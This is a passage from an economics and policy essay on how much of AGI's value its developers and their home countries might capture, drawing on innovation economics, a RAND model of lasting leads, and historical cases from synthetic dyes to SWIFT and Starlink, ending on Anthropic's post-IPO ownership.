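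Finally, Nordhaus combined the 7% initial share and the 20% decay with 3% economic growth and a 10% discount rate. He concluded that innovators capture 2.2% of the present value of their innovations to society, with a range of 1.3% to 3.3% across his estimates. He didn't print the formula for this step. A simple version multiplies 7% by 0.07/0.27, where 0.07 is the discount rate minus growth and 0.27 adds the decay rate. This gives about 1.8%, slightly below his figure but within his range.

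Nordhaus thought investors in the dot-com boom had overlooked how little innovators keep of the value they create. The value of "new economy" companies rose by about $5.8 trillion between 1995 and 2000. He calculated that if those companies could keep 7% of the value they created, their faster productivity growth justified an increase of about $410 billion.

### Why the average may not fit AGI

Nordhaus's figure is an average over very different industries. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of his paper, contrasts weather forecasting, where the knowledge is public and customers get nearly all the benefit, with pharmaceuticals, where strong patents can let producers keep much of it. Nobody knows yet which of the two AGI would resemble more.

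Nordhaus also left out ordinary returns on investment. If a company spends a trillion dollars on data centers and earns a normal 10% return, it makes no extra profit by his definition, but its owners still receive $100 billion a year. A government would care whether those owners lived in its country. AGI would need a great deal of capital, so this omission could be large.

Very fast growth is another problem. With productivity growth of 1% a year, Nordhaus's central values give an extra profit of about 0.4% of costs. With 15% growth the formula gives 21%, and as growth approaches 20% the result rises without limit. He designed the formula for small innovations, so these results are not forecasts. But Aschenbrenner expects growth of tens of percent a year, and at that speed an innovator could invent new things faster than competitors copied the old ones.

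The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, gives a more basic reason for doubt. In his model, AGI means that computers can do all valuable work given enough compute. Some of that work, such as producing energy or moving goods, is a bottleneck, meaning the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, and output then grows as fast as compute does. A worker can earn no more than the value of the compute needed to replace them. Wages are higher on average than before AGI, but as compute keeps growing, labor's share of national income approaches zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of compute.

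None of this requires a monopoly, since Restrepo assumes competitive markets. He also treats AGI as a recipe, separate from the compute that runs it. If the recipe spread, the lab that discovered it might earn very little while the owners of data centers became extremely rich. Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, describes the long-run limit and says little about the first few years. Still, his model suggests that a country should care about who owns the compute at least as much as about who discovered the recipe.

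Even if an AGI laboratory kept only 2.2% of the value it created, that figure would not show how much its home country gained, because the customers who may get the other 98% can live anywhere. Nordhaus compared American profits with American productivity, and he acknowledged that some benefits of American inventions appear abroad while foreign inventions raise productivity in the United States.

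### Imitation and complementary assets

In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of his 1986 paper, David Teece tried to explain why some inventors keep much more of the gains than others. Much depends on how easily others can copy the invention. Protection is tight when the law or secrecy stops imitators, as with the formula for Coca-Cola syrup, but Teece thought this was the exception. Protection is loose when anyone who understands the idea can use it, as with the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best solution to a planning problem.

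Whether an inventor keeps the gains also depends on timing. Early in an industry's life, companies compete with very different designs, and the inventor may have chosen the wrong one. None of the early makers of steam cars survived once buyers had settled on the internal combustion engine. Once a standard design emerges, companies compete mainly on price, and large-scale production becomes far more important.

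The inventor also needs complementary assets, which are everything else it takes to make and sell the product, such as factories, distributors and repair shops. Some are generic, like a shoe factory that can make almost anyone's running shoes. Others are cospecialized, meaning the asset and the invention depend on each other. Mazda's rotary engine needed mechanics who knew how to repair it, and their special training was worth little without the engine. Teece argued that if an invention is easy to copy and one company controls a scarce cospecialized asset, that company could conceivably take all the profit. EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner, lost the business to competitors that already knew how to sell and service hospital equipment.

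AI labs fall between tight and loose protection. Teece described how chemical companies license a process but keep supplying the catalyst, which the customer can analyze without learning how to make it. The inventor can stop deliveries if the customer breaks the contract. A lab that keeps its weights secret and sells access over the internet has a similar hold on its customers. But its protection is weaker, because a customer can roughly copy a model by training another on its outputs, a method called distillation, and cannot learn to make a catalyst by watching it work.

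Teece also applied his theory to countries. RCA did most to develop color television, but American manufacturers lost most of the profit because they could not make the sets as cheaply as foreign competitors. He warned that the United States could not prosper for long by designing products for other countries to manufacture. Shareholders and executives might benefit from foreign factories, he wrote, but American workers would not. A foreign government could also bargain for part of the inventor's worldwide profits if its country had the world's cheapest production site. If the country offered only its own market, the government could bargain only over sales there. In AI, Taiwan's chip factories put it closer to the first position, and most other countries are in the second.

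*Going Headless?* (2026) applies Teece's ideas to companies that build AI products for particular industries. It concludes, as he did, that when an invention has little protection of its own, lasting profits go mainly to whoever owns the complementary assets.

### The case that labs will keep little

Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo argue in their May 2026 essay *Three theses on AI value capture* that AI labs are in a weak position because their customers can leave at any time and their suppliers have few competitors. Most of the value would then go to chipmakers and to the organizations that use the models.

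Customers can leave because a company that builds software on a language model sends it text and gets text back, and can switch models by editing a setting. Nothing holds them the way friends keep people on Facebook. Cheaper models also limit what the leaders can charge. According to the essay, the most used Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, cost $1.15 per million output tokens (fragments of generated text), while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. A business might be willing to pay far more than $25 to keep its AI, but competition stops the labs from charging that much.

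Market data partly support this. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies purchases through Microsoft's cloud and through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among many models. It finds frequent changes among the leading models and companies, and that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of the same measured intelligence. An earlier study of OpenRouter, *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), finds that many apps use several models at once.

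Buyers don't seem to treat the models as interchangeable. If they did, the open ones should have taken most of the market, but their share of tokens stayed below 30%, according to a passage from the larger study that whoisnnamdi quotes in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. Demirer and colleagues also found that most firms do most of their work with a single model. It seems that customers can switch easily but many would rather pay ten times as much. The price ceiling also depends on how good the cheap models are. A reader who had co-written one of the European proposals that Garicano and Saa-Requejo discuss replied that Chinese open models seemed to be falling further behind, citing a US government evaluation of DeepSeek.

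The labs' suppliers are in a much stronger position. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an analysis of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips. AI chips took 9% of the output of its N3 production process in 2025, and the analysis projected 60% for 2026 and 90% for 2027. Nvidia and the largest cloud companies have multiyear contracts for that capacity, and a newcomer could not get similar terms quickly. TSMC and Nvidia could apparently charge even more, but according to the essay, they ration their products at lower prices to build a bigger market for later.

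Anthropic's 2026 results show both rapid revenue growth and pressure on its profits. When Garicano and Saa-Requejo wrote, the company had earned $4.8 billion in revenue in the first quarter and expected $10.9 billion in the second, along with its first operating profit, of about $559 million. Second-quarter revenue was in fact $11.6 billion and profit was $974 million, according to Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026). Revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, but Anthropic returned to an operating loss, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Compute and infrastructure costs rose from 48% to 58% of revenue, partly because the company spent $5 billion on short-term capacity, which costs significantly more than capacity under long contracts.

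The loss makes Anthropic look weaker than it is, because it includes a non-cash charge of about $2 billion for matching donations. Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026) reports an adjusted operating profit of $2.5 billion, though that was only 15% of revenue, down from 19% in the previous quarter. It also reports a net revenue retention rate of about 900%, which means that existing customers, who could presumably have left, were together spending roughly nine times as much as before.

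Finally, Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that most organizations are not short of intelligence. A tax office could already use AI to find suspicious returns, but officials must still justify every decision against a taxpayer and defend it on appeal. Starting in 2009, the United States spent $27 billion on digitizing hospital records. More than a decade later, doctors were spending about half their day on the records and a quarter with patients. On this view, the gains go to whoever reorganizes work well. A European company could do that with an American or Chinese model, so Europe would not need its own frontier lab.

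This is the least secure of their arguments. *LLMs werden radikal billiger* quotes a passage from the journal version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* reporting that firms responded to falling prices by buying better models. The median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. Developers, at least, seem to want more intelligence when they can afford it. AGI could also do much of the planning that reorganization requires, but it couldn't overrule a reluctant manager or an appeals court, so some of the delay would remain.

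### How a leader could keep more

The leading lab might learn from its users. Garicano and Saa-Requejo concede that Google beat Microsoft in search this way, because more searches improved its results, which attracted more searches. They doubt that it will work as well for AI, with the possible exception of coding, because the most useful data are on customers' own servers and contracts usually stop the labs from training on them. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives this feedback more weight. It describes a market in which a company that stops improving loses its position quickly, but a small early advantage can also grow until one company takes everything.

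A lab can also try to make it harder for customers to switch to a competitor. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a lab and a business that adapts the lab's AI model for its own use. Openness makes the lab's model cheaper to adapt but can also make a competitor's model easier to use. The lab may therefore give up high fees and restrict openness to keep the business from switching. This strategy works less well if the business can take what it has learned to another model.

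Low prices today don't settle who keeps the gains, because companies may plan to raise them later. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) draws on an older "invest then harvest" theory, in which companies charge little while customers are choosing and more once leaving has become expensive. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, reports that the cost of capability at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, fell by around 90% in its first 16 months. It interprets the labs' pricing as a sign that they are putting growth before short-term profit.

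The most extreme possibility is a model that improves itself. If the leader's AI does AI research better than anyone else's, imitators are always copying something out of date. Garicano and Saa-Requejo acknowledge this as the limiting case of learning from use but say little about how likely it is, although their whole argument depends on the gap between the leaders and everyone else staying small.

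A lab with such a model might prefer to use it only internally and sell the results, such as software, drug designs or financial trades. Rivals could not distill a model they could not query, and customers could not compare its price with that of a cheaper model. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) considers a milder form of this. A lab whose model helps develop a successful drug might earn only access fees, but it might also negotiate milestone payments, royalties or a stake in the business. It would then own some of the complementary assets whose owners, in Teece's theory, usually take the profit.

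A lab that withheld its AGI from sale would lose revenue just when it needed money for chips, and it would learn nothing from outside users. It would also have to succeed in industries where it had no laboratories, licenses or sales staff. A company might accept all this if its lead were large and likely to last, but with a lead of a few months, selling as much as possible seems better.

### When a temporary lead lasts

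In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the economist Tobias Sytsma (2026) tries to state the conditions under which a lead lasts. He models two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI adoption and computing hardware. The leader begins with a head start that fades, after which the gaps either close or reinforce each other.

Suppose first that hardware is plentiful. Let m be the rate at which the technology gap would close by itself as the follower copies and catches up, and n the rate at which the gap in use would close. At 14% a year, half of a gap disappears in about five years. Two forces work in the other direction. Wider use teaches the leader how to improve its AI, with strength β, and better AI leads to wider use, with strength ρ. If both gaps tend to close, the lead still grows when:

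βρ > mn

If m and n are both 0.2, their product is 0.04. A lead would then grow if β and ρ were both 0.3, since their product of 0.09 is larger than 0.04, and shrink if both were 0.1, since their product would be only 0.01. The leader can therefore pull away even while the follower keeps copying its technology.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can use its higher income to buy more of it. Let i be the strength of this reinvestment and k the rate at which the hardware gap would otherwise close. As long as k is larger than i, the lead can grow when:

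βi > m(k − i)

A shortage of chips therefore doesn't necessarily help the follower. It slows both sides, but the richer side can buy its way out sooner.

If AI improves itself, m becomes negative. The technology gap then widens without any help from use or hardware, and neither condition is needed.

Sytsma simulated 4,000 cases with head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. The gap between leader and follower eventually closed in 20% to 24% of them, however long the head start was. A longer head start mainly made the surviving leads larger. When investment adjusted quickly, the leader had at least 100 times the follower's income by year 20 in 46% of the cases with a three-month head start and in 62% of those with a 24-month one. Of the 2,024 cases that reached that gap, 1,942 involved self-improving AI. Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80, and the loop between use and quality drove two.

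These percentages depend on the range of cases Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew the technology parameter evenly from a range between a gap closing at 30% a year and one widening at 50% a year, which means five-eighths of his cases assumed self-improving AI from the start. He based the upper limit on a forecast of how much automation would speed up software research, and simply assumed that the leader would keep a quarter of the speed-up. He also says that β and ρ have no empirical precedent. The conditions are more useful than the percentages because they show what to measure.

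They also help locate the disagreement with Garicano and Saa-Requejo, who in effect believe m is large and will stay large. Chinese labs have stayed within months of the American ones, which fits this view for today's models. It is weaker evidence about AI that does its own research, and nearly all of Sytsma's extreme outcomes depend on that kind of AI.

The follower's chances of recovering also depend on the cause of the lead. Sytsma tested what happens if the follower waits until the leader is five times as rich before trying to restrict the leader's technology, hardware and investment. The strongest restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without self-improving AI but in only 12% of the cases with it.

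Sytsma's report, however, treats the leader as an economy and includes no companies. He assumes that everything the leading side earns is available to invest there. A real lab might pay much of its revenue to foreign chipmakers, build its next data center abroad or send profits to foreign shareholders. Each of these would weaken the home country's reinvestment loop even if the company kept its lead.

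### What the home country would receive

A simple formula can put these pieces together. Let V be the total value that AGI creates in a year, after costs. The developer and its suppliers keep a share a as profit, and users get the rest. People in the home country receive a share d of the users' gains. The home government taxes profits at a rate t, and residents own a share h of the companies. Then:

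Home gain = V[(1 − a)d + a(t + (1 − t)h)]

The first part is what users at home receive. The second is the profits tax plus the after-tax profit that goes to shareholders at home. Because *a* includes suppliers' profits, *t* and *h* are averages over the developer and its suppliers. A foreign chipmaker that pays little tax in the home country lowers both averages.

The table uses invented numbers (V = 100, d = 0.4, t = 0.15 and h = 0.7) to compare a world in which competition leaves the companies 10% of the value with one in which they keep 60%.

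| Who receives it | Companies keep 10% | Companies keep 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Users at home | 36 | 16 |
| Treasury, from profits tax | 1.5 | 9 |
| Shareholders at home | 5.95 | 35.7 |
| Home country in total | 43.45 | 60.7 |

In this example the country is better off when its companies are more profitable, because 74.5% of each dollar of profit stays at home (t + (1 − t)h = 0.745), compared with only 40% of each dollar of users' gains (d = 0.40). In general, larger company profits help the country only if t + (1 − t)h is greater than d.

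That condition can easily fail. If residents owned 20% of the companies, 32% of the profits would stay at home, and the country's gain would fall from 39.2 to 35.2 as the companies' share rose from 10% to 60%. With these values of d and t, the country benefits from higher profits only if residents own more than about 29% of the companies. If a country with no lab of its own has 5% of the users' gains, 2% of the shares and no profits tax, its gain falls from 4.7 to 3.2 over the same range. Such a country should want competition among the labs, which is what Garicano and Saa-Requejo recommend to Europe and other middle powers. They suggest that these countries jointly pay for an open model slightly behind the frontier, partly as insurance in case the leaders ration access.

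The total also does not show a large transfer within the country. As the companies' share rises, users at home lose 20 and shareholders at home gain almost 30. The treasury gets only 9 even in the more profitable scenario, so the government would need higher taxes or another source of money to compensate those users.

The example keeps V at 100 in both cases, which favors the companies. A lab that charges more will usually have fewer customers, so some useful work will not get done. If higher prices reduced V below about 72, the country would be worse off in the second case than in the first, even with 70% domestic ownership.

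*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) examines this kind of loss in a country that buys AI from a foreign monopolist. The monopolist charges for access and again for each use. The access fee discourages new businesses, the usage fee raises costs, and both payments leave the country. Workers whom AI replaces move into other jobs and push down wages there. They can lose again if the monopolist raises its price, because products that AI should have made cheaper stay expensive. Athey and Scott Morton add that their model may also roughly describe a country whose own AI companies don't share their profits widely. An American worker who owned no shares could then be in much the same position as a worker in a country that imports all its AI.

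The formula measures only income. The country's gain in the second column of the table is 60.7 whether or not its army can use the model, its rivals have stolen a copy, or its government has any say over the next version.

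## Earlier inventions made first by private firms

Private companies have often been first with a technology that governments later cared about a great deal. The profits and the power did not always go to the same country, and sometimes neither went to the country where the company was based. To allow comparison, each case below covers who was first, who earned the money, what the home government gained, and what it had to do to gain it.

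### Inventions that enriched other countries

In 1856 William Perkin, an 18-year-old chemistry student in London, tried to make the malaria drug quinine and produced a purple dye instead. He patented it and built a factory, and an industry grew up around dyes made from coal tar. British firms led it for only eight years, according to Murmann's history of the industry. German firms then dominated it for decades, and by 1914 they made more than 80% of the world's dyes. Murmann attributes this mainly to education and patent law. German universities trained far more organic chemists, and the successful companies kept close ties with the centers of research. Germany also had no national patent law until 1877, so its companies could copy foreign dyes freely while they were learning the business.

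This did Britain little obvious harm in peacetime, since its huge textile industry could buy good German dyes. The war stopped the supply. Germany had supplied 18,000 of the 20,000 tons of dye Britain used each year, according to Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industrial history. The Science Museum Group's *British Dyestuffs Corporation Limited* explains that makers of explosives and poison gas needed the same chemicals as dye makers. Germany's dye companies could supply them, and provided the chlorine for the country's first large gas attack, at Ypres in April 1915.

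The British government responded by helping to set up British Dyes Ltd. Under the terms recorded in Hansard (1915), the official record of Parliament, the state would lend £1 for every £1 that investors put in, up to £1 million at first, and would grant up to £100,000 over ten years for research. In return, the company could pay no more than 6% a year on its ordinary shares until it had repaid the loan. The government also appointed two directors with special powers to stop the company from treating customers unfairly or pushing into other firms' businesses. Investors had taken 641,509 shares by late April, according to a later answer in Hansard (1915). By July 1916, nearly two years into the war, Britain had regained some use of the technology. Monthly output was double that of May 1915, although shortages of materials still held it back (Hansard, 1916).

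Americans had their own "dyestuff famine". *Statistics of the early synthetic dye industry* (Hagan and Poulin, 2021) quotes an estimate from November 1914 that American companies made 100 chemical dyes for a market that probably used at least 900. Congress gave the industry trade protection in 1916. The government later confiscated 4,706 German-owned patents and licensed 1,246 of them to American firms, according to the Cato Institute's *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) used data on nearly 130,000 chemical inventions and estimated that the licensing raised domestic invention by 20%. But the patents left out much of what a manufacturer needed to know, and DuPont eventually hired chemists away from the German company Bayer.

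Germany's lead gave it decades of income, and military use when it wanted it. Its record in denying supplies to rivals is less clear. The British naval blockade was a major reason German dyes did not reach the rest of the world, and in 1916 a German merchant submarine got through the blockade to Baltimore with dyes to sell. Once the supply had stopped, Britain and the United States built industries that they would probably have left to Germany in peacetime. A government that cut its rivals off from AGI might provoke the same reaction. But Britain needed more than a year to double a small output, and a country facing weapons designed by AGI might not have that long.

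Godfrey Hounsfield developed the CT scanner, which combines X-ray measurements into a picture of the inside of the body, in peacetime at EMI, a British music and electronics company. Doctors first tried it on patients in Wimbledon in 1971, and by 1977 there were 1,130 scanners worldwide, according to the Science Museum Group's *EMI CT Brain Scanner*.

The British state helped at the start. According to Air & Space Magazine's *Fifty Years Ago, the First CT Scan Let Doctors See Inside*, Hounsfield had so little money that he searched scrap bins for parts, until his boss persuaded the health department to buy scanners that EMI had not yet built. The prototype's design cost £69,000 and each production machine sold for £120,000, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *40 years of CT*. But General Electric and other established suppliers soon overtook EMI, for the reasons Teece gave, and EMI had left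 the market by 1980. The Long and Short's *How the Beatles gave us the CT scan* calls the scanner "a big plus for humanity" and a failure for EMI's shareholders. It also disputes the common complaint that EMI spent too little, citing an engineer who had worked on the scanner and remembered it as a big bet. Both accounts may be right if EMI underfunded the project early and spent heavily on it later.

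EMI's CT scanner gave the British government early scanners for its hospitals and a few years of exports. The government could have protected EMI from foreign competition, but British patients would have gained little if that had left hospitals with worse scanners.

AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, lost much more of its advantage in the transistor than the United States did. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain built the first transistor in December 1947 at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm. Bell Labs showed it to the armed forces, which chose not to classify it, before announcing it in 1948. In 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T for monopolizing telephone equipment, which gave the company a good reason to look generous. In 1952 Bell Labs taught engineers from about 40 American and foreign companies how to make transistors. Each company paid a $25,000 advance on royalties. A small Japanese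 company, later called Sony, obtained a license soon afterward.

The lawsuit ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. AT&T kept its telephone monopoly, but it had to license nearly 8,000 existing patents without royalties and stay out of most other businesses. It could not sell transistors on the open market. Texas Instruments, Fairchild and later Intel built the American semiconductor industry instead, and the US military bought from competing suppliers. Japanese companies took much of the market for radios and televisions.

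Washington had control over the firm that invented the transistor and used it to spread the technology. This brought income and military use, but it largely meant giving up on keeping the technology from rivals. The Soviet Union had its own transistors within a few years, so it is not clear that secrecy would have achieved much.

### Governments that gained a hold

Britain did better with oil, though an oilfield is not an invention. In 1908 explorers for what became the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, later BP, found the first commercial oilfield in Persia, now Iran. The state urgently needed a supply because the Royal Navy was converting its ships from coal to oil, and Britain produced almost no oil. Anglo-Persian was short of money and warned that Royal Dutch Shell might absorb it. In 1914 Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, persuaded Parliament to buy a majority of the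 company for about £2 million.

The navy got a long contract for fuel at a favorable price, and the treasury got dividends. The government also appointed two directors who could veto company decisions, though it promised to leave ordinary business alone. Britain got income, fuel and limited control from one purchase because the company needed capital, which a lab that had just built AGI probably would not need.

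The British government owned most of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, but that did not give it control of Iran's oil. Iran nationalized its oil industry in 1951. Britain organized a boycott and helped overthrow the Iranian government in 1953, but the company then got back only a 40% share of a new consortium. Its most valuable asset was in another country, and American AI labs are in a similar position because they get their advanced chips from Taiwan.

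A government can gain power over a company without owning it. Farrell and Newman (2019) observe in *Weaponized Interdependence* that private networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers prefer to connect where others already are. A state with legal power over a hub can use it to watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") and can deny others access to it (the "chokepoint effect").

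The main example is SWIFT, the system through which banks send each other payment instructions. American and European banks founded it near Brussels in 1973, partly to avoid depending on a rival system from the bank that became Citibank. By 2016 it connected about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. In 1992 SWIFT refused to give its data to an international body that fights money laundering. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the data. The subpoena was hard to resist because SWIFT kept a copy of its records in Virginia, and the Treasury secretly used the records to trace terrorists' money.

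Cutting Iran off from SWIFT was harder. In 2012 a US Senate committee approved language that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT, and the European Union then banned SWIFT from serving Iranian banks under EU sanctions. Farrell and Newman think the EU could probably not have done this alone, and that the United States would have struggled if the EU had firmly opposed it. Yet in 2018 SWIFT disconnected important Iranian banks under American pressure, despite EU objections. The United States could apparently act alone, but it lost trust by doing so, and European politicians began to discuss building their own payment channels.

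Under a program called PRISM, the US government could compel American internet companies to hand over data on foreigners, but it had few laws that would let it order them to cut a country off. Successive administrations also had little wish to try, because they thought an open internet was good for democracy and for American business. Farrell and Newman conclude that a state needs laws and agencies suited to its aims, as well as legal power over a network's hub.

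An AI lab that sells access to its model over the internet could be a hub of this kind, since it can see what its users ask and close their accounts. But its control over them would probably be weaker, because AI customers are not tied to one another as SWIFT's banks are, and nobody can disconnect a user who has already downloaded the weights.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, controls Starlink, an internet service that runs on thousands of satellites. It turned the service on in Ukraine within days of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and the Ukrainian army soon depended on it. The US government paid for some of the terminals, but SpaceX still decided where they would work.

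Accounts differ on how Musk used that power. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography reported that Musk had told engineers to turn off coverage near Crimea as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet. Musk replied that the coverage had never been on, and that he had refused an urgent request to activate it because he did not want SpaceX to be part of a major escalation. Isaacson then corrected his account. Musk also pointed to American sanctions on Crimea and said he would have obeyed an order from the president. In 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had separately ordered a shutdown in the fall of 2022 in areas that Ukraine was trying to retake. SpaceX called that report inaccurate.

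Even by Musk's own account, a private owner made a decision about the war that a government would normally make. In 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had a contract with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine, which presumably gave it more say. Russian troops also obtained terminals through intermediaries, and the Pentagon had to work with SpaceX to block them.

A government could secure access to an AI model more easily than to a satellite network. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government holding a model's weights can run it whatever the vendor later decides. Ukraine, by contrast, could not keep a copy of Starlink. Even with the weights, a government would still need chips and updates.

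### The Manhattan Project

The American atomic bomb was a government project rather than a private company's product, and few governments have had such complete use and control of a new technology. The US Army ran the work from 1942, and the government owned the main plants. Companies built and operated many of them under contract, with DuPont charging a fee of one dollar above its costs. In 1946 Congress gave the government ownership of all material that could fuel a bomb and made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it.

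The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb for four years, until the Soviet Union, helped by spies inside the American project, tested its own in August 1949. Britain had done some of the earliest research and sent scientists to work on the project, but the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut it off from most of the results, and it had to build its own bomb. The bomb also brought the United States little income at first, because countries don't sell atomic bombs.

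State ownership of the bomb therefore secured the gains that depended on the government's power to give orders, but did much less to secure the one that depended on other countries not knowing how to build one. It was also easier to arrange than it would be now, because Washington did not have to take the bomb away from shareholders or keep millions of customers supplied during a takeover. A government that wanted control of a frontier lab would start from a position closer to Britain's with Anglo-Persian in 1914.

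### Adoption against invention

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks people pay too much attention to who invents something first. In his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through its whole economy. The usual alternative is the "leading sector" theory that a country rises by dominating a few new industries early.

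Ding's evidence comes mainly from three industrial revolutions, summarized in the Foundation for American Innovation's review of his book, *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024). In Britain, productivity and industrial output took off only decades after inventions such as the spinning jenny, once factories and machinery had spread across many industries. The United States similarly overtook Britain between 1870 and 1914 through its advantage in adopting machine tools, although Britain, France and Germany were all more advanced scientifically, as Ding says in Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal About the U.S.-China Race*. Britain trained too few mechanical engineers. Germany trained many, but taught them theory that had little connection with industry. In the 1980s Japan led in semiconductors and consumer electronics, but the United States used computers more widely,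 and Japan never caught up.

He measures success by productivity, and counts a country as a great power if its economy is both large and efficient. He also tests the theory statistically on a wider group of countries by comparing their training in software engineering with their use of computers. He concludes that the United States is better placed than China to spread AI, and that American leaders worry too much about leaks of the latest inventions.

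The main criticism of Ding's theory is that it works best in hindsight. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects reviews of the book and Ding's reply. Daniel Drezner objects that a government cannot reliably tell which technologies will become general-purpose, and that few politicians will plan for them if the benefits take decades to arrive. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen point out that Ding recognizes good training systems by their results instead of saying beforehand what a good one looks like. Ding grants that he does not specify the details, but he thinks researchers can spot a likely general-purpose technology early, for instance by counting how many different kinds of patents use its vocabulary.

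David Kang explains the Japanese case more simply, arguing that Japan had too few people to match the American economy. Ding answers that Japan came close anyway. In the early 1990s its economy reached 71% of the size of the American one, compared with around 65% for China's today, and its output per person reached about 85% of the American level. These figures show that Japan was a serious rival, but they don't rule out Kang's explanation for why it never caught up.

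Ding's argument is mostly about income. He treats Germany's lead in chemicals as far less important than America's broad adoption of new methods, and for long-run growth he may well be right. But in 1914 Britain could not get dyes or enough explosives, and its long-run growth did not help. A country that lets foreigners be first can lose little income and still be in serious trouble when it needs to use the technology or keep it from an enemy.

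AGI might also spread faster than electricity did. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is a special case because it can replicate itself and replace workers. If AGI could write the software and train the staff, it would do some of the work that, in Ding's theory, requires a large supply of engineers. Organizations would still need time to reorganize, so a country with flexible institutions might keep some of its advantage.

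### What the outcomes depended on

The table compares what each country gained. SWIFT is the only case in which the country with the strongest hold was not the one where the organization had its headquarters.

| Case and country | Income | Use | Denial | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic dyes, Britain | Few profits | Failed in 1914 | None | Limited, from 1915 |
| CT scanner, Britain | A few good years | Early, in hospitals | None | None |
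| Transistor, United States | Large, through other firms | Military and civilian | Little attempt | Used to force sharing |
| Anglo-Persian, Britain | Dividends | Naval fuel | Limited | A veto |
| SWIFT, United States | Little | Surveillance | Against Iran | Partial |
| Starlink, United States | Jobs and taxes | Through contracts | Incomplete | Uncertain |
| Atomic bomb, United States | Little at first | Complete | Four years | Complete |

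Legal power mattered most when a government wanted to deny others a technology or command its use. The United States could subpoena SWIFT's records because a copy was kept on American soil, whereas Britain's majority shareholding in Anglo-Persian could not stop Iran from taking the oilfields. How long a lead lasted depended on how hard the technology was to copy. Well-equipped competitors could reproduce a dye, a scanner or a transistor within a few years. Matching Starlink would require launching thousands of satellites, and replacing SWIFT would require persuading thousands of banks to switch together. Once competitors could copy a technology, the money tended to go to those with the relevant skills, such as German chemists and American makers of medical equipment.

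The state also had to want something and be ready to act. It got its best terms when the company needed something from it in return, as Anglo-Persian needed capital and AT&T needed to keep its telephone monopoly. Grogan argues more broadly that every technology with both civilian and military uses that has changed the balance of state power has come under government authority. The transistor fits this claim poorly, because the armed forces declined to make it secret and the courts later forced its owner to share it. "Government authority" could be defined broadly enough to include this, but then the claim would reveal very little about who benefits.

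These seven cases are weak evidence for a general rule. Historians and economists remember them because of how they ended, and write little about companies whose lead brought their countries only ordinary tax revenue. The conditions also tend to occur together. Germany had good chemists, helpful patent laws and large companies at the same time, so the dye industry alone cannot show how much each contributed.

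A more serious limitation is that none of these technologies could improve itself. Britain's competitors in dyes had time to train chemists and catch up. AGI that did its own research might not give rivals that time, and a shortage of skilled people at home would matter less. The home government would still need legal power over the company and the will to use it, and it might need both before the model existed. Britain acted early in the Anglo-Persian case, when Parliament voted for the purchase about seven weeks before the country entered the First World War.

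## Who owns, supplies and taxes the leading AI companies

A government could not get as much from any single purchase at today's leading AI companies as Britain got from Anglo-Persian in 1914. Several of these companies have separated the right to share in profits from the right to make decisions, and some of the most valuable rights come from supply contracts rather than shares.

### Owners and voters

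Anthropic is the easiest case to follow because it sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to publish its arrangements. After the sale, Amazon held 14.6% and Google held 13.4% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). At the offer price of $83 a share, the stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion, which implies a value of about $1.1 trillion for all outstanding shares. Lichtenberg also gives a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which presumably includes stock options and notes that could later become shares. Amazon holds many of those notes and would own 23.6% of Anthropic if it converted them all, but a contractual cap prevents that for now.

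Neither Amazon nor Google has an ordinary vote in Anthropic. The company's seven co-founders jointly own a separate company that holds one special share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Ordinary shareholders have the other 49.9%, so the founders could still outvote a government that bought every ordinary share on the market.

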